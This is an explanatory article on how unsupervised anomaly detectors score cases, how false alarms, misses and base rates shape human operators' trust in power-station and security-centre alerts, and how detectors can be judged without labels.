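# Human trust in unsupervised anomaly detectors and the role of explanations in monitoring systems

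## What an unsupervised anomaly detector does and what it means to trust it

An unsupervised anomaly detector is a program that scores how unusual each new case is. It learns what ordinary cases look like from data in which nobody has marked the faults, frauds or attacks. Banks run them on card payments, security teams on network traffic, and power stations on sensor readings. The people who receive the alerts have to decide how far to believe them.

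In a coal-fired power station, mills grind the coal before it goes to the boiler. In a hypothetical case, the control-room screen shows a high anomaly score for one mill, but the operator checks the mill's temperatures, pressures and flows and finds every sensor within its limits. The operator can send a colleague out to look, reduce the load on the mill, or carry on. In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues describe a real dashboard that shows anomaly scores for the coal-pulverising system of a power station at Boxberg in Germany.

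A detector's score and the sensor limits can both be correct even when they seem to disagree, because each limit applies to one sensor and the detector scores all the sensors together. *Towards Meaningful Anomaly Detection* (Schemmer, Holstein and colleagues, 2023) describes anomalies in which each value looks ordinary by itself and only the combination looks suspicious. The operator does not have this overall view, so has to either accept the score on trust or disregard it.

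### How a detector scores without labels

Almost all anomaly detectors build a model of normal data, then score each observation by how badly the model fits it (Olteanu, Rossi and Yger, 2022, *Challenges in anomaly and change point detection*). *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines anomalies as the cases x with p(x) ≤ τ, where p(x) is the probability density of x under normal behaviour and τ is a small cut-off. Outside a few fields such as physics, nobody knows p, so every method uses a stand-in for it.

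An autoencoder is a neural network whose first half compresses each set of readings into a few numbers and whose second half rebuilds the full set from them. Engineers train it on readings from normal operation. Because a few numbers can't hold everything, training pushes the network to use regularities in the data. If motor current always rises with coal feed, for example, one number can represent both. The engineers then pass new readings through the network and measure how far the rebuilt values are from the real ones. This distance, called the reconstruction error, is the anomaly score.

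A simplified example shows how the mill can get a high score while every sensor stays within its limits. Suppose the mill has two sensors, coal feed and motor current, both in percent of full load, and the two stay nearly equal in ordinary running. The simplest network stores only their average and rebuilds both readings as that average. Readings of 60 and 62 come back as 61 and 61, so the squared errors add up to 2. Readings of 40 and 80 come back as 60 and 60, so the squared errors add up to 800. If the limits on each sensor are 30 and 90, the operator sees two acceptable values and a score 400 times the usual.

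The isolation forest, which Liu, Ting and Zhou proposed in *Isolation Forest*, isolates anomalies directly instead of first building a profile of normal cases. The program draws a random sample of cases, picks a sensor at random, and splits the sample at a random value between that sensor's lowest and highest readings. It keeps splitting each part, choosing a sensor and value at random each time, until every case is alone or the tree of cuts reaches a depth limit. A case far from the rest ends up alone after few cuts. The program grows many such trees and averages the number of cuts each case needed.

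The standard formula turns that average, h, into a score s = 2^(−h/c), which is near 1 when there are few cuts. The constant c = 2H − 2(n−1)/n adjusts for the sample size n, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1).

With a single sensor, the average can even be calculated by hand. *RIFT* (Szalai and Horváth, 2026) restates an exact formula for an infinite number of trees, each grown on the full sample without a depth limit. The formula divides the width of each gap between neighbouring readings by the distance from the reading of interest to the gap's far end, then adds up the results. Five temperature readings of 70, 71, 72, 73 and 95 give the following values.

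| Reading | Expected number of cuts | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2.71 | 0.48 |
| 71 | 3.42 | 0.40 |
| 72 | 3.46 | 0.39 |
| 73 | 2.83 | 0.47 |
| 95 | 1.13 | 0.74 |

The reading of 95 stands out because a gap of 22 degrees separates it from the nearest other reading, while the full range is only 25 degrees. A random first cut has an 88% chance of falling in that gap and isolating the reading.

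Adding a sixth reading of 96 raises the expected number of cuts for 95 to about 2.1 and lowers its score from 0.74 to 0.60, although 95 degrees is as hot as before. The method assumes that anomalies are "few and different", as *Isolation-based anomaly detection* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2012) puts it, and a fault that keeps coming back is no longer rare. Other detectors have a similar weakness. Olteanu and colleagues point out that past anomalies left in the training data shift the model towards them, so they look more normal than they should. Training on data free of anomalies would fix this, but removing the anomalies already requires a good detector.

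The score also depends on assumptions that there may never be enough data to test. Olteanu and colleagues give the example of an instrument that shows 105 when the true value is 100. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a reading that high turns up about once in 3.5 million measurements. Under a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation, which has fatter tails, it turns up more than once in 2,500. The extreme readings that could show which distribution is right are scarce.

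### From score to alert

The detector produces a score on a continuous scale, so somebody has to choose a threshold above which it raises an alert. According to Schemmer and colleagues, engineers either tune the threshold by hand or set it so that a fixed percentage of the errors lies above it.

With the percentage method, even a healthy mill sets off alerts. A detector that scores the mill once a minute produces 1,440 scores a day, so a threshold at the top 1% of scores from normal running produces about 14 alerts a day. A threshold at the top 0.1% produces only one or two, but any fault that scores between the two thresholds now raises no alert. An alert with no relevant event behind it is a false alarm, and a relevant event that raises no alert is a miss. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and doesn't make the detector better at telling faults from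 normal running.

Some practitioners avoid choosing a cut-off by ranking cases from most to least unusual. Olteanu and colleagues object that ranking only hands the decision to the analyst, who still has to stop somewhere down the list, perhaps when the working day ends. They accept staffing as a valid consideration but want people to state it openly. This seems right, since a cut-off based on the size of the team doesn't indicate how many faults there are.

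### Unusual and relevant

Schemmer and colleagues distinguish between being rare in the data and being the event that the operator cares about, two properties that the word "anomaly" tends to blur. When the station stops a mill for planned maintenance, its readings differ drastically from those of ordinary running and the anomaly score rises sharply, although nothing is wrong. In their other example, New York taxi records, Christmas and a snowstorm both break the usual pattern of trips, but someone looking for extreme weather wants to detect only the snowstorm.

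An unsupervised detector cannot distinguish harmful anomalies from harmless ones, because its training data doesn't record what an event meant or its consequences. A breakdown and a planned stop may be equally far from normal operation and so get equal scores. In the narrow sense, the detector has worked correctly both times, but for the operator, the alert about the planned stop is still a false alarm.

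Extra data can reduce the problem. Ruff and colleagues describe contextual anomalies, which are unusual only for their time or place. For example, a mean daily temperature below freezing would be an anomaly in the Amazon rainforest but not in Antarctica. Similarly, if the engineers feed the maintenance calendar into the detector, a stopped mill on a maintenance day is no longer unusual. But somebody has to think of each harmless cause in advance and find data on it. Start-ups and shutdowns are scheduled, but there may be no schedule for deliveries of coal of a different quality, which the operators at Boxberg also named as a source of anomalies.

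A relevant event also need not be unusual. Ruff and colleagues note that in biomedical data, healthy people often differ from each other at least as much as they differ from patients. A fault that stays within the normal spread of readings gets a low score, and no threshold will separate it from normal operation.

### Why the operator cannot check the detector

People learn how far to rely on most tools by watching them succeed and fail. To tell success from failure, they need the ground truth, meaning what really happened in a case, established independently of the detector. Four obstacles keep the operator from getting it.

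The events an operator cares about are rare, so their share of all monitored cases, called the base rate, can be tiny. Suppose a mill has four serious faults a year. A detector that catches only half of such faults still has a 1 in 16 chance of catching all four and looking perfect. A detector that catches nine in ten has about a 1 in 3 chance of missing at least one. After a year of experience, the operator may therefore prefer the worse detector.

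Operators also learn late, if at all, whether an alert was correct. One field operator at Boxberg told Dix and colleagues that strange running noises from an engine are audible only to someone standing in front of it, so someone has to walk there to find out. Acting on an alert can also make it impossible to tell whether the alert was correct. If the operator reduces the load and the mill keeps running, either the alert prevented a breakdown or none was coming.

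Unsupervised detectors also lack labels to test them against. A supervised detector learns from cases that people have already marked as faulty or healthy, so its developers can hold back some of those cases and count how many it gets right, and the operator can ask for that figure. An archive of sensor readings may hold terabytes of data but no record of what was wrong with the machine, in which case developers cannot calculate the figure. Olteanu and colleagues call unsupervised models notoriously difficult to evaluate, because each rests on its own hypotheses about the data and scores best on the measure that matches them.

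An operator remembers walking to the mill for a false alarm, but a missed fault looks exactly like a quiet shift. For months, a detector that misses most faults can seem no different to the operator from one that catches nearly all of them, until something breaks badly enough for everyone to notice. On the job, the operator learns about the detector almost entirely from its alerts, which are a small and unrepresentative sample of what it does.

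### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The standard terms for this situation come from research on autopilots and process control. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The control room operator is uncertain because they don't know whether the mill is failing, and vulnerable because they will have to answer for the outcome.

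Reliance is what the operator does, which includes acting on an alert and, for most of a shift, leaving the mill alone because there is no alert. Lee and See distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, because other factors also affect reliance. An operator may trust the detector but have no time to use it. Workload and self-confidence also affect what people do, whatever they think of the machine. Anyone who infers trust from behaviour will confuse these influences with trust.

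Trustworthiness is a property of the detector, namely how well it actually performs the job people rely on it for. The definition has to include the job because a detector that flags every departure from normal running is trustworthy for finding unusual readings but may still be poor at finding failing mills.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and connect it with misuse, where people rely on a machine in conditions it is unfit for. In their example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Trust that falls short of the system's capabilities is distrust, and leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

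Calibration is about the general level of trust, and Lee and See add two finer measures, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how sharply trust responds to differences in capability. If nine in ten alerts from one detector are real and only two in ten from another, an operator who trusts both about equally has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust follows the particular part of the system or the moment. A detector trained on steady running may be good during normal operation and useless during a start-up. An operator with high temporal specificity will trust it less during the start-up and trust it again afterwards.

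Even well-calibrated trust doesn't guarantee good decisions. Suppose half of a detector's alerts are real, and the operator knows this and acts on a random half of the alerts. The operator's average level of trust matches the detector's accuracy, but only about half of the decisions are right, which is no better than acting on every alert or on none. Appropriate reliance means following the detector when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The operator can't do this without some information about the individual case, beyond the detector's record.

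Lee and See write that people base their trust in a machine on its performance (what it has done so far), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why somebody built it). The operator of an unsupervised detector lacks most of the evidence about performance because the detector's output is hard to check. Its purpose is little help, since the designers built it to find unusual readings and the operator wants to find faults. Much of the operator's trust must therefore depend on process, and according to Lee and See, trust with a single basis can be volatile and fragile. This dependence on process partly explains why researchers have put so much hope in explanations.

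### Interpretable models and added explanations

There are two ways to let an operator see how a detector works, which *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (Yuan and Wu, 2022) calls intrinsic and post-hoc interpretability. A person can follow an intrinsically interpretable detector from input to output. The simplest example is a fixed limit on a single sensor, where a temperature above 90 degrees fully explains the alarm. Post-hoc interpretability means computing an explanation afterwards for the output of a detector that nobody can follow. Post-hoc methods commonly change or remove one input at a time and observe how the output changes, or calculate how sensitive the output is to each input. The operator sees the results in forms such as each sensor's share of the score or the readings that would have raised no alert.

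An interpretable detector lets the operator see how it reached its result. An explanation added to a detector is a separate calculation, and it can misdescribe how the detector works even when the detector's result is correct. An accurate explanation can also be of limited use. In the toy mill, where the coal feed reads 40 and the motor current reads 80, changing either reading to match the other reduces the reconstruction error to zero. The operator learns that the two readings are inconsistent, but not whether the mill is clogging or an instrument has drifted.

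Surveys of the field covered these questions only gradually, and mostly with a focus on the model. In 2020 Ruff and colleagues used explanation techniques as a research tool, to enrich their own comparison of detection methods. Two years later Yuan and Wu published a survey of trustworthiness itself and listed five properties that a trustworthy detector should have: good detection performance, interpretability, fairness, robustness against attack and protection of privacy. They also observed that most explanation techniques came from supervised learning, and that those for detectors mainly dealt with single anomalous points. Explaining anomalies that depend on context or on a whole group of readings was harder, and they called it "greatly needed". The operator who sees a strange score but normal sensor readings is dealing with one of these harder anomalies.

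All five properties describe the detector, not what an operator believes or does. Researchers have mostly not tested whether explanations lead to trust, but some still start from that assumption. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) opens by stating that interpretability is essential for user trust, then compares how well different explanation methods work on autoencoders for sound. When Schemmer and colleagues searched the literature for their 2023 paper, they found many explainable detectors but no study that had tested whether the explanations helped people investigate an anomaly.

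## How false alarms and missed events change operators' trust

Operators judge a detector mostly by its alerts. The share of those alerts that turn out to be real depends on both the detector's quality and how rare the relevant events are.

### Why a good detector can raise mostly false alarms

Suppose a detector scores 10,000 cases a day, and 10 of them are events the operator cares about. It catches 90% of those events and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990 cases, so the operator receives 9 true alerts and about 100 false alarms. The alert precision, which is the share of alerts that correspond to relevant events, is therefore about 8%, even though the detector classifies 99% of ordinary cases correctly.

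In 2000 Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to computer break-ins. The formula behind it is Bayes' theorem. If b is the base rate, d the share of relevant events that raise an alert, and f the share of all other cases that raise one (the false-alarm rate), then

precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

When the base rate b is tiny, 1 − b is nearly 1, so false alarms far outnumber true alerts unless the false-alarm rate f is also tiny. People who judge by intuition tend to ignore b, an error called the base-rate fallacy. The formula gives these results for the same 10,000 cases.

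| Share of events caught | False-alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alarms a day | Alert precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100% | 1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 | 10 | 33% |

Catching every event barely raises precision, while cutting the false-alarm rate by 90% raises it to 47%. The detector in the last row misses half of all events, but its alerts are four times as likely to be real as the first detector's, so an operator who judges by alerts alone would prefer it.

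Axelsson's own figures are harsher. He imagined a small computer installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so one record in 50,000 is relevant. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one ordinary record in 100,000, a third of its alerts would be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only 2% of its alerts would be real. These results depend partly on the assumption of ten records per intrusion. An impostor using a stolen account might leave odd traces in far more, and Axelsson conceded that his scenario may fit that kind of anomaly detection less well.

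Axelsson had to guess how many false alarms a person would tolerate. He assumed that a security officer could work with a detector if half of its alerts were real, but suspected that most operators would already have lost faith in it at that rate. He knew of no experiments on this in computer security, so he drew on research in power stations, paper mills and similar plants.

### Acting on alerts and relying on silence

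In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguished two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting when there is an alert. Reliance means refraining from action as long as there is no alert. Lee and See use "reliance" for both, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for Meyer's narrower idea.

A rational operator's compliance with alerts would depend on their precision, and reliance on silence would depend on how often silence is right. In the example of 10,000 cases, about 9,890 raise no alert and only one of those is a missed event, so silence is right 99.99% of the time. Without the detector, silence would still be right 99.9% of the time, because only 10 of the 10,000 cases are events. In Axelsson's calculation, too, silence was almost always right, however few intrusions the detector caught.

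If compliance with alarms and reliance on silence were independent, false alarms would reduce only compliance, and misses would reduce only reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this on 32 students. Each student tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge's value left a safe range. Half of the 80 scored trials, each 30 seconds long, included a failure.

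One group had no aid, and a second had a voice alert that was always right. A third group's alert sounded at all 40 failures but also on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The last group's alert never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers scripted these alerts in advance and did not use a real detector. They told the participants which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | Time to report a failure | Time after a correct alert | Agreement with correct alerts | Agreement with correct silence |
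|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | – | – | – |
| Always right | 0.42 s | 0.41 s | 96% | 93% |
| Many false alarms | 1.91 s | 1.69 s | 93% | 92% |
| Many misses | 0.88 s | 0.37 s | 100% | 82% |

Participants with the miss-prone aid reacted to its alerts as fast as participants with the perfect one. But they stopped assuming that no alert meant no failure, and their tracking suffered because they kept looking at the gauge. False alarms worsened participants' responses both to alerts and to their absence. Participants with the false-alarm-prone aid took more than twice as long to report a failure as those with no aid, apparently because they checked the gauge before believing an alert. Their tracking was also poor on trials without an alert, although this aid never missed a failure.

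Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to distrust the whole system. The evidence for their broader conclusion, that false alarms do more harm than misses, is strong for the gauge but weaker for the tracking task, where the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Other experiments disagree about whether the two responses are independent. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) cites several that support independence. Among those that challenge it, the paper includes *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, a later test by Meyer himself, with Wiczorek and Günzler.

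Dixon and colleagues' finding about false alarms probably applies to unsupervised detectors too, since people at work do discover many of the false alarms. Their finding about misses depends on feedback that workplaces lack, and without that feedback a miss can't reduce anyone's trust. At the end of every trial, the screen flashed green or red to show whether the participant had responded correctly, so participants soon learned of any failure that both they and the aid had missed.

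### Crying wolf and matching the odds

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond slowly, or not at all, to an alarm system that has often been wrong. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a habit known as probability matching. About 10% used an all-or-none strategy, either responding to every alarm or ignoring them all.

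*The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation, reports the same results and describes the experiment's design. Alarms of low, medium or high urgency interrupted 138 students while they worked on other tasks, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the other task also had modest effects on how often the students responded.

Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who responds to all of them is right 75% of the time. A person who matches by responding to a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). If only 25% of alarms are true, ignoring all of them is right 75% of the time, and matching is again right 62.5% of the time.

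Counting right choices gives a missed event the same weight as a wasted check, which is rarely appropriate in monitoring. In the example with 8% precision, an operator who checks all 109 alerts finds 9 events, at about 12 checks each. Checking every alert is worthwhile if catching an event is worth more than 12 checks. An operator who matches the odds checks about 9 alerts and finds 0.7 events on average. The detector flags nine out of ten events, but the operator and detector together catch fewer than one in ten. Because 8% is well below the 25% that Bliss and colleagues tested, this calculation shows how many events operators would miss by matching the odds, but it can't predict how people would behave.

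Manzey and colleagues ran four laboratory experiments with 256 participants, using simulated alarm systems whose alerts were right 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. In the first experiment, participants could not check the alarms, and most left a significant number unanswered when half or fewer were true. This cry-wolf effect was much smaller in the second experiment, where participants could compare each alarm with the underlying data. It stayed small when checking took more work, but the workload from an additional task affected it.

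These alarms did not come from unsupervised detectors either. Operators of unsupervised detectors will probably respond to the odds as the participants did, because that response didn't depend on how the system produced its alarms. But checking will help them only if they have something to check against. The coal mill operator, who has to send someone out to find out whether an alert is real, is more like the participants who could not check at all.

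### Alarm fatigue in security teams

Alarm fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from handling too many alerts, most of which need no action. Probability matching depends on the proportion of false alarms, while fatigue also depends on their number. At 8% precision, ten alerts a day are a nuisance, but at a thousand a day even an operator who wants to check every alert will run out of time.

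In 2013 attackers stole credit-card data from customers of the US retailer Target. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, recount that a newly installed detection tool had raised an alarm about the malware. Target's security operations centre in Bangalore, which monitored the company's networks and decided which alerts were real, passed the alarm to a second team in Minneapolis, which ignored it. Staff had also switched off a function that could have deleted the malicious file automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues think the team may have been sceptical of the alarm, which would fit the cry-wolf effect. We can't tell from one case whether the team would have acted if it had seen fewer false alarms.

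Alahmadi and colleagues also surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres. Twelve agreed that most intrusion detection systems produce an overwhelming number of alerts, and four disagreed. The respondents who reported more than 100,000 alerts a day worked in teams of fewer than 20 analysts. That is over 5,000 alerts per analyst, or about one every six seconds of an eight-hour shift. The teams therefore depend on software that merges related alerts into fewer alarms.

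However, low trust doesn't always lead to low compliance. One lead analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that 99% of the team's alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them". Analysts who monitor networks for paying customers tended to forward too many alarms because they feared fines or looking incompetent. Participants in the experiments could choose whether to respond to an alarm, but analysts at work often have to follow contracts and written procedures.

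### What analysts count as a false positive

An earlier study had found that analysts did not see false positives as a significant problem, which seemed to contradict the survey and what most researchers believed. Alahmadi and colleagues therefore interviewed 21 practitioners from seven security operations centres, most of them in Britain, and found that the term "false positive" covered two kinds of alarm. Some alarms are raised when no security-related event has taken place. Far more often, according to the interviewees, the tool has correctly detected what it was built to find, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for the activity. One interviewee called these alarms "benign triggers".

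Outdated versions of Java are an example of a benign trigger. A detection rule correctly reports each vulnerable copy, but a company that needs old software may have hundreds of copies and no plans to remove any. Alahmadi and colleagues therefore interpret the lead analyst's 99% as consisting mostly of benign triggers, not as a measure of how often the tools were wrong.

Several of the stories involve behaviour that an unsupervised detector would also flag. One team investigated a flood of unfamiliar network traffic before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling anyone. An analyst found a customer's network silent on a Friday and later realised that Friday was not a working day there. Another team investigated heavy traffic from a customer to an outside company, then learned that the customer had just bought that company. In each case the data really were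 unusual, as with the mill that stops for planned maintenance.

A benign trigger is still a false alarm to the operator, but the distinction matters to whoever has to fix it. A more accurate model of normal traffic would not have helped with the company purchase, because the traffic was abnormal and the analyst needed to know about the purchase. Alahmadi and colleagues argue that developers should count benign triggers separately, because a single false-positive rate makes a tool look broken when it may only lack information about the organisation.

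Asked what was wrong with their alarms, the interviewees complained about missing context and missing reasons. Some commercial tools give only a one-sentence description of an alarm and keep the detection logic secret, and one incident responder said that he could not have much respect for an alarm like that. Analysts had more respect for alarms from rules that they had written themselves for the network in question. From these interviews Alahmadi and colleagues derived five properties that an alarm should have:

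- Reliable: it depends on features that do not change from week to week, as internet addresses do.
- Explainable: it comes with a reason that the analyst can understand and judge.
- Analytical: it supports the questions that analysts ask when they investigate.
- Contextual: it takes account of the machines involved and of the business, including its working hours.
- Transferable: engineers can adapt the tool to each organisation's network.

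The list records what analysts want, but the study did not test whether alarms with these properties lead to better decisions. Nearly all the experience behind the list comes from tools that match fixed rules, since only two of the 20 survey respondents used machine learning. The request for context and reasons probably applies even more strongly to unsupervised detectors, because an anomaly score only indicates that something is unusual, while a fixed rule identifies the pattern it matched. One interviewee distrusted machine learning, arguing that a program that learns what is normal will raise many false alarms because people don't do the same thing every day.

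### A count of real alerts

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured how common benign triggers are, which interviews can't establish. They compared 115.6 million alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the security operations centre of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois with the security team's reports on successful attacks. The alerts came from a network monitor with hand-written rules, so the exact shares don't apply to unsupervised detectors, but the problem of sorting alerts afterwards does. For alerts from December 2020 to July 2022, the researchers also determined, as far as they could, why the rules had raised each one.

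| Reason for the alert | Number of alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

Alert precision depends on which events the team cares about. About one alert in 13,000 is real if only successful attacks count, but at least 27% are real if failed attempts count as well. The number of alerts also differs from the number of events, because a single attack produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts in the first row.

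The benign triggers included 2.7 million alerts set off by outside companies the centre had hired to test its defences, and 2.6 million about failures of the logging software. Identifying them took a lot of manual work with two of the centre's analysts, because many of the harmless causes were undocumented. The most persistent apparent attacker in the records, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a security team member had set up to test the blocking system. The researchers still could not explain almost a quarter of the alerts. Operators on shift have much less time per alert, so the precision they remember is partly guesswork.

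The records provide mixed evidence on the cry-wolf effect. In November 2021 an attacker broke into a database server at 3:42 in the morning, and the first alert followed two minutes later. An analyst blocked the server at 7:11, after some 1,100 alerts. The analysts may have grown numb to alerts, or few people may have been on duty at night. Yang and colleagues found that the centre discovered most attacks during working hours. In another case, the team caught someone mining cryptocurrency on the centre's computers through one relevant alert, on a day with 24,921 alerts. The team had added rules for cryptocurrency mining after the monitor missed an earlier incident. Analysts can evidently still respond to a rare true alert, at least when they have reason to trust the rule behind it. True alerts that analysts never acted on would not appear as successes or failures, and some may be among the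 unknown cases.

Eleven successful attacks occurred during the period the alert records cover, and the network monitor raised no useful alert for four of them. The owners of the hijacked accounts noticed two of those four, and other people or tools found the other two. Eleven attacks are too few to give a reliable miss rate, and four in eleven is probably too low because the list leaves out attacks that nobody noticed.

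The monitor mostly caught noisy attacks. Its alerts usually came from what attackers did after breaking in, such as scanning other machines or guessing passwords, and it tended to miss attackers who stole a few documents or sent a small number of emails. In the database case, it raised no alert before or during the break-in. Yang and colleagues write that the attack could have been difficult to detect if the intruder had done nothing further.

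### Automation bias

Operators can also trust a detector too much. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid without enough checking. It can lead operators to act on a wrong alert or miss an event because there was no alert. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes apparent over-reliance of this kind as a recognised source of bad outcomes in many uses of computerised decision support. The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty is an example.

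Both forms appeared in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues. Participants with the false-alarm-prone aid wrongly agreed with 35% of its false alarms, although they knew about its weakness and could see the gauge. Participants with the miss-prone aid wrongly accepted its silence in only 5% of the failures it missed. The 5% figure is probably much too low for real monitoring, because these participants knew that the aid missed failures, and half of their trials contained a failure.

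In a plant where nothing is wrong 99.99% of the time that the detector is silent, an operator who checks the machine during a quiet shift almost always finds nothing. Each check on its own may well be a waste of time, but an operator who stops checking entirely will notice only the events that the detector catches. After enough checks that find nothing, stopping still seems sensible.

An operator can therefore have both alarm fatigue and automation bias, doubting alerts because most are false and assuming that nothing is wrong when there is no alert because that is nearly always true. There is no single answer to whether that operator trusts the detector too much or too little. Experienced analysts claim some independence from their tools. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that people can detect anomalies that automated systems miss, and 11 said that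 they sometimes rely on experience and intuition to detect attacks instead of monitoring alerts. Nobody compared these self-reports with what the analysts did.

### What operators can learn from experience

By investigating alerts every day, operators get a rough idea of what share are false alarms, even if some cases remain doubtful. When each alert shows the rule that triggered it, they can also learn which rules to take seriously. This is harder with an unsupervised detector that gives every case the same kind of score, because alerts with equal scores may have different causes.

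Operators can learn almost nothing about missed events from alerts. An operator who receives 9 true alerts and 100 false alarms a day might have a detector that catches 9 of 10 relevant events, or one that catches 9 of 90. The operator's daily experience of handling alerts and the alert precision are the same in both cases. Even the second detector is right more than 99% of the time when it raises no alert. To tell the two detectors apart, the operator needs a count of relevant events from another source.

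The answers to the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues fit this pattern. Of the 20 practitioners, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raise alarms without a real event, and 2 disagreed. On whether their tools frequently miss events, 5 agreed, 6 disagreed and 9 were neutral. A neutral answer can have several explanations, such as some tools missing more events than others, but it is also the natural answer for practitioners who have no way of knowing what their tools miss.

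Teams learn about a miss when somebody outside the monitoring system reports it, as the account owners in Illinois did. Otherwise they have to look for misses, for instance by checking a random sample of the cases that raised no alert. A team that judges the detector by its alerts can easily make it worse while believing it has improved. If operators complain about false alarms, the engineers can raise the threshold or switch off a noisy rule. The operators then see fewer alerts, and if a larger share of them are real, their trust recovers. The detector may now miss more events, but these raise no alerts, so the operators have no reason to complain again.

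## Judging a detector when there are no labels

Operators' impressions are a poor guide to how well a detector works, so a team needs another way to estimate what share of alerts are real and what share of relevant events raise an alert. With a correct label for every case, the team could calculate both directly. Without labels, it can calculate statistics from the detector's scores, use such statistics to tune the detector's settings, plant artificial faults in the data, or pay people to investigate a sample of cases. These methods are listed roughly from least to most expensive, so a team will probably try them in that order.

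### What published figures measure

Most teams start with published test results. Researchers usually test unsupervised detectors on labelled data and keep the labels out of training. A common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The F1-score, also common, is the harmonic mean of alert precision and the share of events caught, and it depends on the alert threshold.

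A team without labels often cannot achieve published F1-scores. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) tries every possible threshold on the test data and reports the highest F1-score, a protocol that it calls standard but that requires labels. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) calls a threshold chosen this way an oracle. *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (2026) also uses labels to find its thresholds, and presents the resulting F1-scores only as an example of what could be possible.

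AUC needs no threshold, but it can be high for a detector that is useless in practice. Suppose 10 of a day's 10,000 cases are relevant events, and each scores below exactly 100 ordinary cases. Every event still outscores about 99% of the ordinary cases, so the AUC is about 0.99, but an analyst who reviews the 100 highest-scoring cases finds none of the events. Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2023), in *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?*, ask whether AUC gives a false sense of comfort, and examine variants that emphasise accuracy at low false-alarm rates.

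AUC also doesn't measure how far the anomalies outscore the normal cases. *Bounded AUKS* (2026) proposes measuring the distance between the two sets of scores, because they may be very close even when the ranking is good. The method sets its range of thresholds from normal cases alone, but measuring the distance still requires some known anomalies.

### Internal criteria

An internal criterion rates a detector using only the data and the detector's scores. *How to Evaluate the Quality of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms?* (Goix, 2016) tested two such criteria, the Mass-Volume curve and the Excess-Mass curve. *On Anomaly Ranking and Excess-Mass Curves* (Goix, Sabourin and Clémençon, 2015) had introduced the Excess-Mass curve. Both criteria assume that anomalies lie where data are sparse. A good detector's normal region, the set of possible readings that would raise no alert, should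 therefore contain most of the recorded cases and as little empty space as possible.

Let R(u) be the normal region when the threshold is u, P the share of recorded cases inside it and V its volume. For an anomaly score that rises with strangeness, the two curves are

MV(α) = the smallest V(R(u)) for which P(R(u)) ≥ α

EM(t) = the largest value of P(R(u)) − t·V(R(u))

The Mass-Volume curve shows the volume a detector needs to enclose a share α of the cases, so a lower curve is better. The Excess-Mass curve shows the share enclosed minus t times the volume, so a higher curve is better.

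In the toy mill from earlier, coal feed and motor current stay nearly equal during normal operation. If both range from 0 to 100, the possible readings form a square with an area of 10,000. Suppose an autoencoder raises an alert when the two readings differ by more than 4. Its normal region is a diagonal strip with an area of 784. A simpler detector checks each sensor separately against limits of 30 and 90, so its normal region is a square with an area of 3,600. If each region holds 95% of the recorded cases, the autoencoder is better on Mass-Volume, with 784 against 3,600. At t = 0.0001, it is also better on Excess-Mass, with 0.95 − 0.08 = 0.87 against 0.95 − 0.36 = 0.59.

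But suppose the mill's typical fault raises both readings to 95. The strip includes that point, so the autoencoder misses the fault, while the simple limits catch it. The autoencoder still scores better on both criteria, because neither depends on where the faults are.

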